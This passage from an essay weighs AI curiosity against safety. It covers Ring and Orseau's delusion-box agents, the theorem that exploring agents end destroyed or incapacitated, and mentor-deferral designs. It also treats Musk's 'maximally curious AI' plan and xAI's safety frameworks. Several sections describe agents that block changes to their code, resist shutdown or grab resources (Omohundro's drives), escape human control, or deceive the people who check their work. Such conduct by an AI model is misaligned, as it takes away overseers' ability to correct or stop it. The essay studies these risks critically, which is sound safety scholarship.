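Even where the argument succeeds, it answers only half of Aquinas's concern. An agent that gains nothing by fooling itself is well placed to reach a true estimate of things. But how it treats the man next door depends on how it directs its power of knowing, and its resistance to self-deception may make that treatment worse. The knowledge-seeker still needs the neighbour's blood, while a reward-maximizer that has found its delusion box needs nothing from him, except perhaps to be left alone.

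Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can change an agent's code. They argue that the reward-maximizer with a delusion box comes to behave like an agent whose only task is to survive, since it can keep getting the highest reward as long as nobody alters it. The knowledge-seeker has to do more than survive, because staying intact is not enough to teach it anything. But it too must prevent changes to its code to keep choosing its actions intelligently, and Ring and Orseau say the threat of death makes it more timid. An engineer who found out about the blood sample and wanted to correct the program would pose such a threat.

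They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended when the box is present. That is a good reason to trust that it will pursue knowledge, but it doesn't assure us that the neighbour is safe, because an agent that takes his blood is also pursuing its objective.

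## The proof that tireless exploration ends in destruction or incapacity

An agent that never stops exploring can harm itself as well as others. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that, unlike the knowledge-seeking agent, explore for a purpose, which is to find more reward. They proved that if such an agent explores enough to meet a well-known standard of long-run performance, in a world where it has repeated chances to destroy itself, it will eventually either take one of those chances or stop having them.

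### Doing well in every computable world

The standard is *asymptotic optimality*, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined in 2011. It compares the agent with someone who already knows how the environment works. Let V_π(h) be the value of the agent's policy π after a history *h*, meaning the discounted reward it can expect from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be the value of the best possible policy from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

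V*(h) − V_π(h) → 0

as the history grows longer. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over its lifetime goes to zero.

Suppose one lever gives a point two times in three and another gives a point one time in three. An agent that pulls the worse lever only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on meets the weak standard, because those steps become a negligible share of all its steps. It doesn't meet the strong standard, because it still falls short at each of those steps. An agent that pulls the worse lever with probability 1/*t* at step *t* can meet both standards, though it never stops testing that lever. It makes about 14 such pulls in the first million steps and about 28 in the first trillion.

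Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy available from its current situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that an agent could therefore destroy itself on the first step, receive no further reward, and still be asymptotically optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Sublinear regret is a stricter standard because it counts what the agent could have earned from the beginning. Theorists already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps where traps exist. The newer result is more troubling because it shows that even the weaker standard leads to ruin.

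Much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, which means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1, so the agent can recover from every mistake. A hallway whose doors open from both sides is ergodic, unless the robot can fall down a stairwell and not climb out. Video games are close to ergodic because a character who dies starts again. Cohen and colleagues object that because this assumption rules out catastrophes, a method built on it may fail catastrophically when it is false.

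The proof replaces the assumption of ergodicity with one called "No Heaven". Under this assumption, the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, so no course of action can earn it nearly the highest reward forever. The agent can still receive the highest reward infinitely often. For example, if it receives 1 and 0 on alternate steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, its value never rises above 1/1.9, or about 0.53.

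### One more press of the button

The proof relies on Cohen and colleagues' "Try Everything" lemma. If a program can recognize a situation and that situation keeps recurring forever, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out each computable plan of fixed length from that situation infinitely many times.

Suppose a robot is in a room with a button that does nothing. The robot has a steady value of 0.6 from other work. It presses the button 1,000 times and then never again. A second world is identical except that the 1,001st press brings a reward of 1 at every step for ever. This world is computable too, because its program needs only the first world's program and a counter. The robot would see and do the same things in both worlds, since it never makes the press that would reveal the difference. In the second world, its value would therefore stay at 0.6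 for ever, although one more press would raise it to 1.

Asymptotic optimality has to hold in every computable world, including this one, so the robot cannot be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must press the button a 1,001st time. The same argument applies to the 1,002nd press and to every press after that. The No Heaven assumption matters here because a robot that already had a value close to 1 would lose nothing by ignoring the button.

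The argument about the button extends to longer plans one step at a time. Suppose the plan is to take a key, unlock a cabinet and drink what is inside. By that argument, the agent takes the key infinitely often. Each time it holds the key, there is a computable world in which unlocking the cabinet once more would yield reward forever, so the agent must sometimes unlock the cabinet. Once it has done so often enough, the same reasoning applies to the drink.

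Asymptotic optimality has to hold in every world rather than on average across them, so it makes no difference if the agent gives the lucky 1,001st press a probability of only one in a trillion. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and sensibly did not try, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

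### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem follows quickly from the lemma. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognizable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed, computable plan would bring the event about with at least some probability ε greater than zero. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely many times. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after *n* separate attempts is at most

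(1 − ε)ⁿ

which goes to zero. If the drink in the cabinet destroys the robot one time in a hundred, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 drinks and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Therefore, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

Cohen and colleagues named the theorem after the case in which the event is the agent's own destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent "incapacitated". An advanced agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself, as people do, so one that has lost all such means has probably lost many other abilities too. They mention psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient a dangerous capacity. They don't apply the word to a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself.

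The term "incapacitated" is less secure than "destroyed". Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined, and they admit that, on a given definition, destruction might become inaccessible for some odd reason without any real loss of ability. If engineers made a robot indestructible, it would count as incapacitated under the theorem, although it could still do everything else it did before.

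The theorem also covers events that happen to other people. An asymptotically optimal agent that can take the neighbour's blood while he sleeps will eventually do so, unless it stops having opportunities. It doesn't need to want the blood or expect to gain much from it. The same holds for good events, such as curing him.

Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. In this version, the event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

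### The agents that meet the standard

Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. One uses Thompson sampling. It picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, maximize reward most of the time but explore by the knowledge-seeking agent's method. BayesExp explores in bursts, whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

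Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, plans "expeditions" of every length *m* and is more likely to follow one if it expects to learn more from it. At each step, its chance of following a particular expedition is

min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. With η = 1, Inq follows a one-step expedition that promises 0.2 bits with probability 0.2, and one that promises 3 bits with probability 1/2, the highest the formula allows. For a two-step expedition the limit is 1/12 at each step. Inq decides afresh each time, so the chance that it chooses to explore in this way at both steps is at most 1/144. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq meets the strong standard if its horizon is bounded, meaning that it doesn't become more and more far-sighted as time passes.

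An agent that explores at random with probability 1/*t* at step *t* would not explore enough in some worlds. Suppose a door is open only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over its whole life, the agent would explore while the door is open an average of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 time, so it may never learn what is behind the door.

Inq starts with a prior of finite entropy, so it has only a limited amount to learn, and its chance of exploring falls towards zero. But it never stops exploring, because some hypothesis always remains on which the next press of the button brings reward for ever. All three agents try everything in this way, even in worlds that do contain a heaven.

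Nobody could run Inq exactly. No computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so the strong theorem doesn't directly apply to any program an engineer could write. The theorem also gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated, so a robot it applied to might work safely for centuries. This makes it a poor basis for predicting what will happen to a particular machine. It is a better argument against asymptotic optimality as a design goal, because a machine built closer to that goal would be more likely to try every available action.

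### When stopping is the better bet

The "good enough effect" keeps a reward-maximizing agent from learning more, but this may save the agent in a dangerous world. Cohen and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that follows its beliefs can reasonably stop exploring.

The agent has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either never gives a reward, or gives none before some unknown step *i* and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step *i*, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, and less for each later step. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

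If it never tries the second action, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries once, at step 0, and keeps to whichever action that trial favours. There is a 1/4 chance that the second action already pays, which is worth 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and then earns 0.5 as before. The value is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so an early trial is better than none.

Now suppose that the agent tries again at step 100 and receives nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the second action never pays rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most

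102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than the 0.5 it can have by leaving the second action alone. This calculation generously assumes that if the second action ever pays, the agent gets the full benefit at once. Cohen and colleagues don't work out the best policy for the steps in between, but they show that after a failed trial at step 100 or later, the agent should not try again.

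This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, since the second action might still start to yield rewards later. Even so, calling it negligent would be harsh. Unlike Aquinas's hound, it stops exploring while it still has something to learn, but it does so because it expects to lose more by learning it than it would gain.

Stopping exploration is not always right, however. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) gives an example where neither an agent that always explores nor one that ever stops is optimal. In one version, the agent does best by exploring half the time forever. Stopping also does not guarantee safety, since an agent may meet a trap before it stops. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior.

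### Mentee

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's own proposal, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee would otherwise explore, it lets the mentor choose the action and observes the result. The mentor acts instead of answering a question. The rest of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Mentee starts with probabilities for two sets of hypotheses, one about how the world works and one about how the mentor behaves. The chance that it hands over control rises with the information it expects to gain about both:

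β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min { 1, (η/m) × expected information gain }

The sum runs over stretches of every length *m*, including stretches that began a few steps earlier. With η = 0.1, a single step expected to yield 2 bits adds 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the probability. A step expected to yield 10 bits or more adds the maximum of 1/2.

Cohen and colleagues proved that if Mentee's horizon is bounded, the chance that it defers goes to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. The first result holds because Mentee's priors have finite entropy, which limits how much information it can gain. To keep deferring at some fixed rate, it would have to keep expecting to learn, and the total information gained would eventually exceed that limit. The second holds because Mentee comes to predict accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor, so it would change its own plans if they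 were doing worse.

The mentor doesn't need to be the best at the task, or even to recognize danger. An overseer who vetoes risky actions must recognize them, and Cohen and colleagues accept that vetoing is the better arrangement where it works. But they think that in a complex world a person may avoid some deadly sequence of actions only because it is too long and strange to occur to them. Mentee benefits from that kind of avoidance too.

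An approximate version of Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever, so an agent that entered ten unknown cells had about an 11% chance of missing every trap. The dispensers, which gave 1 point three times in four, were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than BayesExp, Inq, the Thompson sampling agent and the mentor itself. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points, while the three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

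The same three agents had done well in the 2019 paper, on grids without traps. Cohen and colleagues found little difference between them on the smaller grid, while Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling on a larger one. So the traps explain the change, and they caught approximate versions of the agents as well as the ideal ones. The experiment is weaker evidence for Mentee's design, because only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were, and a mentor who wanders at random is easy to beat.

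Mentee's safety guarantee is also narrow. The agent explores as safely as its mentor, but may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes wrongly from what it has seen.

### Lawful teachers and safe ones

Two of Aquinas's disorders look relevant here, although Cohen and colleagues don't discuss him. One is learning from an unlawful source. Mentee depends entirely on its teacher, and its readiness to follow someone else's guidance resembles what Aquinas calls *docilitas*. He too thinks it matters a great deal who the teacher is.

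But Aquinas and the theorists would judge teachers by different standards. Aquinas forbids people to consult demons about the future, even if the demon is right. Mentee, by contrast, needs a mentor who will not walk into a trap. A surgeon with poor judgement is a lawful teacher by Aquinas's standard, but an agent that learned surgery from him could cause a disaster. A demon who knew where every trap was and avoided them all would meet the theorem's requirement for a mentor. A designer who cares about both standards has to ask whether the agent may learn from a mentor and whether that mentor is careful enough to follow.

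The other relevant disorder is study beyond one's capacity, which Aquinas objects to because people who attempt it easily fall into error. Inq's predictions about the results of any course of action eventually become accurate if it lives long enough, but it is in danger because it learns by acting. A student who misunderstands a hard book can return to it with a better teacher, while a robot that drinks from the cabinet may be unable to try again. Manson's man, who swallows a substance to learn whether it is poisonous, is closer to Inq than anything in Aquinas's article.

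Aquinas's limit does resemble Mentee's situation in one useful way, since both depend on the learner. Cohen and colleagues compare their problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she can recover from most mistakes, and they will accept a broken arm but not a broken neck. Meanwhile she learns enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate, and something beyond her at five may be ordinary at twenty.

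### Later work on asking for help

Nobody appears to have refuted the theorem, and later researchers have mostly studied what an agent can achieve safely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor for help and whose only aim is to avoid irreparable mistakes. They prove that in general an algorithm must either ask its mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn when no mistake was irreparable, both the agent's errors and its rate of asking can shrink towards zero.

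Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the basic difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent cannot tell in advance which is which, so no agent can guarantee a good result without outside help or further assumptions.

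Their criticism of asymptotic optimality goes further than Cohen, Catt and Hutter's. By that standard, an agent that chooses Hell counts as a success from then on, because no action could help it any more. They extend this criticism to Mentee, whose guarantee compares it with a mentor starting from wherever Mentee has ended up. The guarantee still holds if Mentee falls into a trap while pursuing reward, because a mentor starting in the same trap would do no better.

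Plaut and colleagues therefore compare the agent with a mentor who makes his own choices from the same starting point. They give an algorithm whose average shortfall per step goes to zero on this stricter measure, while it asks for help less and less often. They have to assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one carries over to others like it.

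The guarantee also takes effect slowly when situations differ in many respects. Over *T* steps with *n* dimensions of difference, the total shortfall can grow as *T* to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the limit on the average shortfall with ten dimensions and a million steps is still about 0.53 per step. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting the agent with a set of examples could improve this a lot.

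Sometimes an agent has no mentor to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that can abstain, which is useful if doing nothing is known to be safe. It is still hard for the agent to find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them.

Another approach is to make the agent itself pessimistic about the unfamiliar. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) eventually performs at least about as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less. Cohen and Hutter expect such an agent to do somewhat better than a human mentor, but they prove this only for a toy case.

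Ebtekar and Cohen's more recent design is simpler. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible, where *L* is large. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. Suppose that after some unprecedented event it gives a probability *q* to receiving −L for ever. Its value is then at most

1 − (L + 1)q

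and it hands control to a mentor whenever its value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a probability of one in 500 is enough. The agent also defers at random, with a probability that falls as *t* grows, so that it can learn from its mentors.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove a guarantee that Mentee lacks. For any event that a short program can recognize, a large enough *L* ensures that the agent's own reward-seeking will never cause the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the program doubles the *L* required.

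This caution applies to good events as well as bad ones. If a discovery is easy to describe but beyond the mentors' abilities, the agent may never make it. Unlike Aquinas's student, who can hope to outgrow his teacher, this agent has to wait for a mentor to make such a discovery first. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if someone can establish that they are safe.

They have not tested the design, and nobody could compute it exactly. Its safety also depends on mentors never causing the bad event themselves, even when they take over in a situation the agent has created. The agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

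## The proposal that a maximally curious AI would be safe

When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because it would find a world with people more interesting than one without them. His proposal relies on this interest to protect everyone. Similarly, the knowledge-seeking agent's only reason to keep the man next door alive was that it expected to learn more from him.

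### Musk's argument

Musk had described part of the idea that April. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, he told Fox News that he planned a chatbot called TruthGPT, which would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. In July he explained on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio service, why he thought such a system would be safe. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), quote him at length. His argument runs roughly as follows:

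1. Superintelligent AI is coming whether or not anyone wants it, so what people can still choose is what it will seek.
2. An AI that seeks above all to understand the universe will preserve what it finds interesting.
3. It will find humanity much more interesting than the absence of humanity.
4. Such an AI will therefore preserve humanity.

Musk said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He took the second premise for granted and supported the third by arguing that the other planets, the moons and the asteroids, even combined, were probably less interesting than humanity.

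Musk offered curiosity as an alternative to programming morality into AI, as Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"* also reports. He argued that someone would have to decide whose morality to program. He also feared the "Waluigi effect", named after the Nintendo character who is the opposite of the hero Luigi. In this theory, teaching an AI to be good also teaches it what the opposite is, so a small disturbance could turn it bad.

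Alexander sympathizes with the first reason. He finds it creepy to give an AI the morality of one group of people, and he worries that this could end moral progress. He sees little evidence for the second reason. OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard to oppose Nazism, and he has never seen it start praising Hitler. If the effect were real, it would also threaten Musk's plan, since a maximally curious AI could turn into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

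### What a curious AI might do with people

Alexander's first objection is that the plan would be bad for people even if it worked. Scientists are very interested in fruit flies, but that interest seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and then study the rest of the species in simulation. It might also lose interest, as he says researchers did after occasionally building colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

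Musk's third premise compares humanity only with its absence, while an AI that maximizes interest would compare every option open to it. If I(x) is how interesting the AI finds a state of the world *x*, the premise says

I(people) > I(no people)

but people are safe only if

I(people living freely) ≥ I(anything else the AI could bring about)

"Anything else" includes people in tanks and the sentient lizards that Alexander imagines replacing us. The second inequality would also have to stay true no matter how much the AI learned.

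Whether the claim could remain true depends on how "interesting" is defined. Suppose a woman drinks tea on nine mornings in ten and coffee on the others, at random. An AI that seeks surprise would rather watch a fair coin, because the coin is harder to predict. An AI that seeks information gain would lose interest in her choice of drink once it had learned the odds.

Humanity is much harder to learn about than one neighbour, and history keeps putting people in new situations, so the AI's interest in humanity could last far longer. But Musk's argument works only if that interest is permanent. Alexander suspects that some very boring thing would rank above people under most formal definitions of curiosity. The television that distracted the surprise-seeking agents is a real example.

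### What training would install

Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to build a maximally curious AI. Engineers reward some behaviour and punish other behaviour, and many different goals would lead to the same rewards.

He imagines an AI that earns rewards for acting curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity its makers can think of. But the goal it has actually learned may be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system, since there would then be no atoms left to locate. Another AI might pass the same tests while being curious only about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, since children would make the world more complicated.

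Alexander says every AI company has this problem, but he expects curiosity to make it harder. Companies can practise on systems that follow orders, because such systems are already useful for office work, but it isn't clear what a maximally curious system would do in an office. Researchers also hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI to help solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, but a curious AI might prefer to study something else, such as insects.

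Another advantage of an obedient AI is that its owner can tell it to try being maximally curious, and to stop if it starts dissecting people. An AI whose basic goal is curiosity has no reason to stop when asked.

### Musk's defence

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk answered several objections of this kind and added a step to the argument. He said that understanding requires minds, so an AI that wants to understand the universe should want intelligence to spread and survive. It should also want humanity to continue, because a curious mind would like to know where humanity will go.

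Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. "Understanding the universe" could mean having the answers or continuing to find things out. The danger arises when an AI's goal is to have the answers, as with the one that empties the solar system. An empty solar system would poorly serve an AI that seeks information gain, because its goal is to keep finding things out.

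Patel asked why the AI wouldn't prefer something more interesting than people. Musk granted that robots will make up most of what colonizes the galaxy, but he said that eliminating humanity would gain the AI only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike. He said the AI would also lose the information associated with humanity and never see how humanity might have developed.

This is his strongest reply. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. The reply is weaker for the years before the AI can use that light, when all the mines and power stations within its reach are on Earth. It also addresses only extermination. An AI that kept people in tanks would lose some information about how they live when free, but it might gain more from its experiments. Mowshowitz adds that the AI could make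 its robots different from one another.

Musk does not claim certainty. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and that trying is better than not trying, since people could not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. He and Alexander really do disagree about control, because Alexander's alternative is an AI that obeys. If Musk is right, obedience won't last, but nobody could correct an AI whose curiosity was badly trained either, which makes Alexander's second objection more serious.

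*Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) describes Musk reportedly putting the same view to staff at Cursor, a company that SpaceX had bought. He reportedly said that AI will inevitably escape human control and that his company must therefore build it first. Landymore says this makes no sense, because it wouldn't matter who had built an AI that nobody could control. But it would matter if the builder could settle the AI's values before losing control of it, which is roughly what Musk told Patel. His company would then have only one chance to get those values right.

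### Interest in people and care for them

The prying neighbour whom Aquinas criticized may find other people fascinating without wishing them well. They are the object of his inquiry (what it is about) but not its end (what it is for). This distinction undermines Musk's second premise, which assumes that whatever the AI studies will benefit from being studied.

Augustine's spider makes the point more simply, since his interest in it did nothing for the fly.

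Patel objected that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but chose to give them protected zones. However, researchers also used chimpanzees in medical experiments for decades because they wanted to find things out, so concern for the animals explains the protected zones better than curiosity does.

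Musk expects that AI will most likely be good for mankind, but he would want to be there to see it even if it isn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). His curiosity doesn't depend on things going well. An AI that wants to see how humanity turns out could likewise have its curiosity satisfied by any outcome.

Alexander's fruit flies make the same point without theology, and a secular critic could say that the AI would value people only as a means to knowledge. Aquinas gives no better prediction of what a curious AI would do, but he is more useful on how to repair the plan. Alexander's examples might lead a designer to look for a better definition of "interesting", one that rates free people above people in tanks. If the designer succeeded, the AI would treat people well because it found them interesting, and would stop if it found something more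 interesting. Aquinas's distinction suggests changing the purpose of the inquiry instead. For him its due end is God rather than humanity, so a secular designer would have to use a substitute such as the human good.

By Aquinas's distinction, a curious AI would be at fault even if it watched humanity from a distance forever and never interfered. Alexander has no reason to object to such an AI, since nobody would come to harm, but its knowledge would still serve no end beyond itself. Aquinas would call that a vice in a person. It is hard to say who would be worse off if a machine had the same fault, and a designer concerned only with safety could reasonably ignore it.

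### What xAI's safety documents rely on

Musk still defends the idea. In a video that circulated in early 2026, he says his intuition is that a maximally curious AI is the safest kind (quoted in The News International, *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*). His February 2026 statement announcing xAI's merger with his rocket company SpaceX still included the aim "to understand the Universe" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

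xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) mentions understanding the universe in its first sentence. But to reduce the risk of losing control of its models, xAI says it trains them to be honest and to have "values conducive to controllability", such as obeying some instructions ahead of others. It set one numerical threshold for this risk: a model may be released if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares the model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

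The next version, dated 31 December (xAI, 2025), describes training models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes that could severely harm others. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's 2023 complaint about AI companies that teach their models "this is good, and that's not good".

The version of xAI (2026) that took effect on 30 June 2026 gives the company's mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". xAI defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its safeguards are human oversight that can keep up with more capable models, training against deception and flattery, and tests of agents in closed environments. Curiosity is not among them. xAI also assumes that it can keep control, which Musk doubts in the long run.

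xAI's published policy documents don't treat curiosity as a safeguard. They don't describe training in enough detail to rule out a curiosity reward. But when Patel asked how xAI would stop its models from cheating to earn rewards, Musk talked about tools for tracing errors inside the network and about testing designs against physical reality. The policies also don't fully show how xAI handles safety in practice. Liberal.gr, relaying reports by TechCrunch and The Verge, quotes an unnamed former employee who called safety a dead area at xAI. According to Mowshowitz, Musk responded to such criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job there.

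The company's current website suggests a better version of the idea. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* describes building AI to advance *human* comprehension and help researchers make discoveries. Mowshowitz points out that a goal of understanding the universe requires humans only if they are the ones who are to understand it, as they are in the website's description. The AI inquires for the sake of people who want to know something, and doesn't merely study them. This version doesn't need people to be interesting, though it still depends on training that can install the intended goal.

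### Truth-seeking as honesty

Musk often uses "truth-seeking" to mean accuracy and honesty. He complained in 2023 that ChatGPT's training made it say untruthful things, and he told Patel that he wants Grok, xAI's chatbot, to say what is correct rather than politically correct. He thinks making an AI lie could drive it insane. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know what it was. On Musk's reading, HAL concluded it had to deliver them dead.

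Aquinas's criticism of curiosity does not apply to truthfulness, which he treated as a separate virtue, connected with justice because people owe it to one another. An assistant that gives the right time for the train to Leeds and then stops is accurate and honest without any desire to learn more.

But Patel argued that seeking the truth is different from telling it. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did rigorous physics while serving terrible governments. An AI could likewise understand physics perfectly and still lie to its makers about the engine it had designed for them. When Musk replied that nobody can fool physics, Patel answered that an AI could still fool the people who check its work.

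Grok shows how hard it is to train for truth-seeking even in this modest sense. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, criticized xAI for marketing a "blatantly antisemitic" model as truth-seeking. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Grok eventually needed an instruction not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. A program that checks its owner's opinion to settle a disputed question is seeking information, but from a source unlikely to contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to seek the truth does not make it robustly care about truth, which is close to Alexander's second objection.

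Even if xAI solved that problem, honesty would not provide the protection Musk claims. An honest AI that intended to keep people in tanks would tell them so if they asked. They would have a chance to stop it only if they asked early enough and could still switch it off.

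## Knowledge sought as a means: the theory and the Medicare portal case

Musk's AI would seek knowledge above everything else. Most AI systems have some other job and seek knowledge because it helps them do that job, which makes knowledge an *instrumental goal*. An assistant that plans a trip, for example, checks the timetable only to plan the trip.

### Why agents with different goals would want to know things

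In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would, unless its designers took special care, resist being switched off, try to break into other machines, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this even without any love of power, because it can't win games while it is off and it plays better with more computers. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that an advanced system will have them unless something counteracts them.

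Omohundro's list covers self-improvement, rational choice, self-protection, acquiring resources, and two ways a system guards its goals, but it has no separate entry for knowledge. Knowledge comes in mainly through rational choice. A rational agent in his sense weighs each action by its probable results, so it does better when its probabilities are more accurate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012 in *The Superintelligent Will*. He claimed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. A system for curing malaria and a system for selling mosquito nets have different purposes, but both would do better with information about where mosquitoes breed. Bostrom puts knowledge under "cognitive enhancement", alongside better reasoning.

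He also lists exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may need little knowledge of its own. Knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store, so an agent may prefer to do without some of it. An agent's goals may even require ignorance, as when someone wants her birthday party to be a surprise.

The mathematician I. J. Good had already proved the core of this in 1967. If gathering information uses no resources and nobody reacts to it, then it never lowers the payoff, on average, of an agent that maximizes its expected payoff, because the agent can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so the conclusion holds for many different goals.

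### What a fact is worth

Good's result says only that information is worth zero or more. The *value of information* says how much more:

value of information = E[ max_a E(U | a, o) ] − max_a E(U | a)

Here *U* is the agent's payoff, *a* is an action it could take, and *o* is what it might learn before acting. The first term is the payoff the agent expects if it learns *o* and then picks the best action, averaged over everything it might learn. The second is the payoff it expects if it has to choose now.

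Suppose an agent can take a safe option that pays 6, or a risky one that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance. The risky option is worth 5 on average, so without further information the agent takes the safe one and gets 6. If it could learn the outcome in advance, it would take the risky option when that pays 10 and the safe one otherwise:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

Learning the outcome first is therefore worth 8 − 6 = 2.

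Now suppose the safe option is worth 11. The agent takes it whatever the risky option turns out to be worth, so learning the outcome has no value. Learning it would still resolve 1 bit of uncertainty, so the knowledge-seeking agent would look in both cases.

The value falls steadily between these two examples. For a safe payoff *s* from 5 to 10, it is 5 − *s*/2. It is highest, at 2.5, when *s* is 5 and the agent has no reason to prefer either option. It is zero when *s* is 10, because the risky option can then do no better than the safe one.

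Unreliable information is worth less, and some of it is worth nothing. If a tip is right 80% of the time, a favourable tip raises the risky option's average to 8, and after an unfavourable one the agent takes the safe 6. The average is 7, so the tip is worth 1. If the tip is right only 55% of the time, a favourable one raises the risky option's average to just 5.5. The agent would take the safe 6 either way, so it has no reason to ask, even though the tip carries about 0.007 bits of information.

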